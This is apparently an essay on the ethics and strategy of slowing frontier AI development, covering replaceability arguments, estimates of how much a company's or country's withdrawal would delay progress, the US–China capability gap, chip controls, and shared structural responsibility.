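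Glover addressed separately the excuse that one person's share is too small to matter. Suppose a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, so no villager would notice any one bandit's theft. The villagers still go hungry, and Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, an engineer who does a thousandth of the work on a dangerous model cannot count her share as zero, though she can still say that somebody else would have done it.

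Glover answered the scientist by listing other effects of refusing. The scientist could do more useful work, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose jobs for their social benefit. His refusal might lower his colleagues' opinion of weapons research, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also build on one another, as when a party loses votes, starts to look hopeless and so loses more. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal.

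If all these effects were too small, Glover accepted the argument. He thought that refusing to take part just to keep one's own hands clean was self-indulgent if it left other people worse off. He ended by adding that when the argument succeeds, it may be better not to publicize the fact. Such discretion makes sense in an assurance game, because telling everyone that their rivals will continue makes them more likely to continue themselves.

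Someone who refuses to do harmful work would sometimes be replaced by a person who would do more harm. *George the Chemist* (Talanker, 2021) discusses a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George opposes research on chemical and biological weapons but could take a job in it that would otherwise go to someone more eager. An executive's claim that someone else will build a model is an excuse, but the claim that someone worse will build it is a reason, which the executive has to support by showing that the company is more careful than its rivals.

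### What one company's withdrawal would buy

Suppose the leading company would reach some level of capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 15. If the leader withdraws and nothing else changes, the world gets there three months later. But some of the leader's staff and customers will probably move to the rival, which can then work faster:

| Increase in the rival's speed | Month in which the rival gets there | Effect of the withdrawal |
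|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 months' delay |
| 10% | 13.6 | 1.6 months' delay |
| 25% | 12 | No delay |
| 50% | 10 | 2 months sooner |

A 25% increase in speed would require about 50% more research staff on the same chips, according to the equation Tadepalli used for research progress. The rival would need fewer new staff if it also got the leader's chips. The delay could exceed three months only if the rival had been relying on the leader's work or chose to slow down too.

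OpenAI came close to losing its staff in this way in November 2023. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him, and he was reinstated within five days. The board had not said it wanted to slow down, and many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale. Still, the directors had the legal power to replace the chief executive but could not make the change last.

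The gaps between American developers are short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out on 7 August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score on 18 November, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost equalled it six days later. If OpenAI had never released GPT-5, people might have waited about three and a half months for a model as good. This estimate is rough because the scores have margins of error of several points, and Google might have moved more slowly without competition from GPT-5.

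### How far behind Chinese developers are

If all American developers withdrew together, the length of the delay would depend on how far behind Chinese developers were. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that they were about six to seven months behind, and that the lag would grow to 13 or 14 months if they could not follow American work. It compared Chinese developers to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another.

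The estimate starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk then uses the think tank IFP's calculation that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of that through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

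Distillation can be very effective. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Chinese developers can also buy training data a few months after American developers do, at a lower price, and reuse methods that others have shown to work. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

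ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and perhaps without an agreement with China. If American companies kept new models private for six months longer, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to copy. Limits on chips would reduce the lead more. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose about three months, or roughly half the lead that Epoch AI measured.

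These figures depend on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If Chinese developers have caught up partly by using chips more efficiently, stopping the copying would not double the gap. ChinaTalk argues, without measuring it, that this is unlikely because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. It also thinks that American companies keep finished models private for longer than Chinese companies do, which would make the true lead about two months longer than the headline figures.

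The lag of 13 or 14 months is also based on the assumption that Chinese developers could not follow American work at all. In a real pause, they could still learn from every model already released, and they might start to rely less on copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason is that he thinks imitation can narrow the gap but makes overtaking difficult.

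Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers are closer. NDTV (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July. On an index that favours everyday tasks, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind, and Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027 if the trends continued. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was about five months behind by a preliminary estimate, and Chinese models would never take the lead if the trends continued.

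Most of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The case for a pause depends more on how long Chinese developers would take to reach the present American level. scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. This supports ChinaTalk's view that the United States could slow down by a few months without losing its lead. It does not support stopping alone for years, because Chinese developers would eventually overtake American ones even if they progressed slowly.

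### Whether the rival is willing, and whether it would be worse

Chinese officials seem unlikely to slow down at an American's request. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's September proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Its guest Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

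But a company that will follow a leader might not have started on its own. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI helped create one of the rivals that American companies now cite as a reason to continue.

Anthropic argues that if authoritarian governments led in AI, they would set the rules and could automate repression. This is a serious reason to care who leads, but it doesn't justify an American company racing its nearest rival when that rival is also American. It also leaves open how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington that question and getting no clear answer. If any lead can seem too small, competition with China will always be a reason not to slow down.

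### Why a small group may be easier to change

In the 2025 example, OpenAI's withdrawal would have delayed AI development by about three and a half months. If all the American developers had withdrawn together, the delay might have been seven months or more. If the Chinese developers had joined them, it would have lasted until somebody else obtained enough chips and staff. Each group that joins therefore makes it more worthwhile for the others to stop.

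Agreement is easier when few companies are involved. Five companies form ten pairs that have to trust each other, while fifty form 1,225. But in a small group, each company can do more damage by breaking the agreement.

Very few companies can supply a newcomer with chips. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that the most advanced production, at TSMC in Taiwan, relies on extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML in the Netherlands has made. China's SMIC is still far behind, with more faulty chips and worse performance. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that a shortage of chips and capital was holding back Chinese developers. If the American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments acted together, they could keep advanced chips from companies that refused to join an agreement. They could also require data centres to report large training runs.

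Control over chips would affect the speed of AI development much more than its purposes, because a chip that runs an assistant for nurses can also run a switchboard with no staff. Governments would struggle to control chips that companies already own, and China would have more reason to build its own machines.

More efficient training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on chips. Suppose a government caps training runs at 50,000 chips, and the next level of capability takes 90,000. If better methods cut the requirement by two thirds each year, a company could reach that level with 30,000 chips after one year and 10,000 after two. 80,000 Hours (2026) compares this to limiting a car's fuel while engineers improve the engine. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, and more companies could train such a model.

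Open models create a different problem, because nobody can recall them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. A government that later restricted chips could do little about the copies people had already downloaded. But running and adapting a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training a much better one, so open models weaken control over how AI is used more than control over who can build the most advanced models.

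Relying on a small group also leaves most people without a say, which is Leo XIV's objection to private control of AI. An agreement among five chief executives could slow AI development and still leave schools and hospitals with whatever the five had chosen.

### Responsibility for a structure

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat but cannot pay the deposit of three months' rent. Everyone she deals with obeys the law and treats her decently, yet she and her children may become homeless.

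Young argued that everyone whose ordinary actions help produce such a result shares responsibility for changing it. They are not guilty in the way a thief is, and they can meet this responsibility only by acting with others. How much each should do depends on their power, privileges, interest in change and ability to organise. Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that people who keep failing to act must eventually deserve blame.

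Leo XIV reached a similar position in paragraph 79 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wrote that some economic and cultural systems produce inequality "almost automatically", and he recalled John Paul II's phrase "structures of sin". John Paul traced these structures to the acts of people who set them up and make them hard to remove, so he left more room for blame than Young did. But both thought people make such structures and can act together to change them. On this view, an AI company can be under pressure from its rivals and still share responsibility for it, because it puts the same pressure on them.

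In paragraph 13, Leo compares shared responsibility to the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls, where each family had its own section. The comparison suits an international pause, since one missing section can make the rest of a wall useless. Other work, such as making one widely used model easier to monitor, helps even if nobody else joins in.

### What this asks of four people

When an engineer leaves a company, someone else usually takes her job. Suppose she does 100 units of work a year and her replacement would do 95. The company loses only 5 if she leaves. But if she then does 100 units a year testing models, in a job that would otherwise go to someone who did 60, she adds 40. This difference shows why Glover asked what else the scientist could do. The engineer should be more reluctant to leave if she insists on careful tests and her replacement would not.

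She could also stay and try to change the work. The Online Ethics Center describes an engineer, Gerald, who is considering a job developing pesticides he thinks nobody should use. One friend suggests doing the job badly, and another steering the work in a different direction. Doing the job badly would mean deceiving his employer every day, and Glover warned that such pretence tends to spread to the rest of a person's life. Arguing openly for a different project is more honest, and colleagues can join in.

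A chief executive has more power, and rivals notice what she does. If she says competition prevents her from slowing down, she should support rules that bind every competitor, as Amodei did in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. She can also let inspectors in and say in advance which test results would make her stop.

An investor who sells shares mostly passes them to somebody else. Investors have more influence when a company needs new money, because they can make inspections a condition of the loan. A pension fund that owns shares in several rivals has less reason to care which one wins, so it can press all of them to accept the same safety rules.

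A legislator can bind every developer in her country at once, so only foreign rivals could take their place. She could also make opponents say how large a lead over China would be enough, and propose a limit on the pace of development that lapsed if the lead fell below that size. Whether the limit lapsed could depend on how the lead was measured. If the minimum were four months, the limit would stay in force under one of scaling01's comparisons for Kimi K3 and lapse under the other.

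### The risk in each explanation

A structural explanation can excuse powerful people, so it helps to check whether they try to change the rules that supposedly force them to act. An executive who wants to slow down but cannot do it alone should welcome a law that slows everyone, and one who pays to prevent such laws may prefer to race. Greg Brockman helped set up a campaign fund against strict AI rules in 2025, but in 2026 he and Altman proposed limits on capability. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer standards that companies agree on among themselves.

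Campaigners who believe the course is set by choice may focus on persuading leaders who will soon be replaced. If they persuade a chief executive to pause for a year and the board dismisses her after two months, they gain only those two months, and her successor learns not to listen to them. Anthropic's founders are harder to remove because they hold a majority of the votes, but their staff and customers can still leave.

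Campaigners still have to persuade somebody, because people also make the laws and contracts that shape what companies do. It makes sense to concentrate on decisions that will outlast the person who makes them. If a chief executive promises to be careful, her successor can drop the promise without telling anyone. A successor who wants to get out of a binding contract with outside inspectors has to break it or negotiate a way out, and the inspectors will know.
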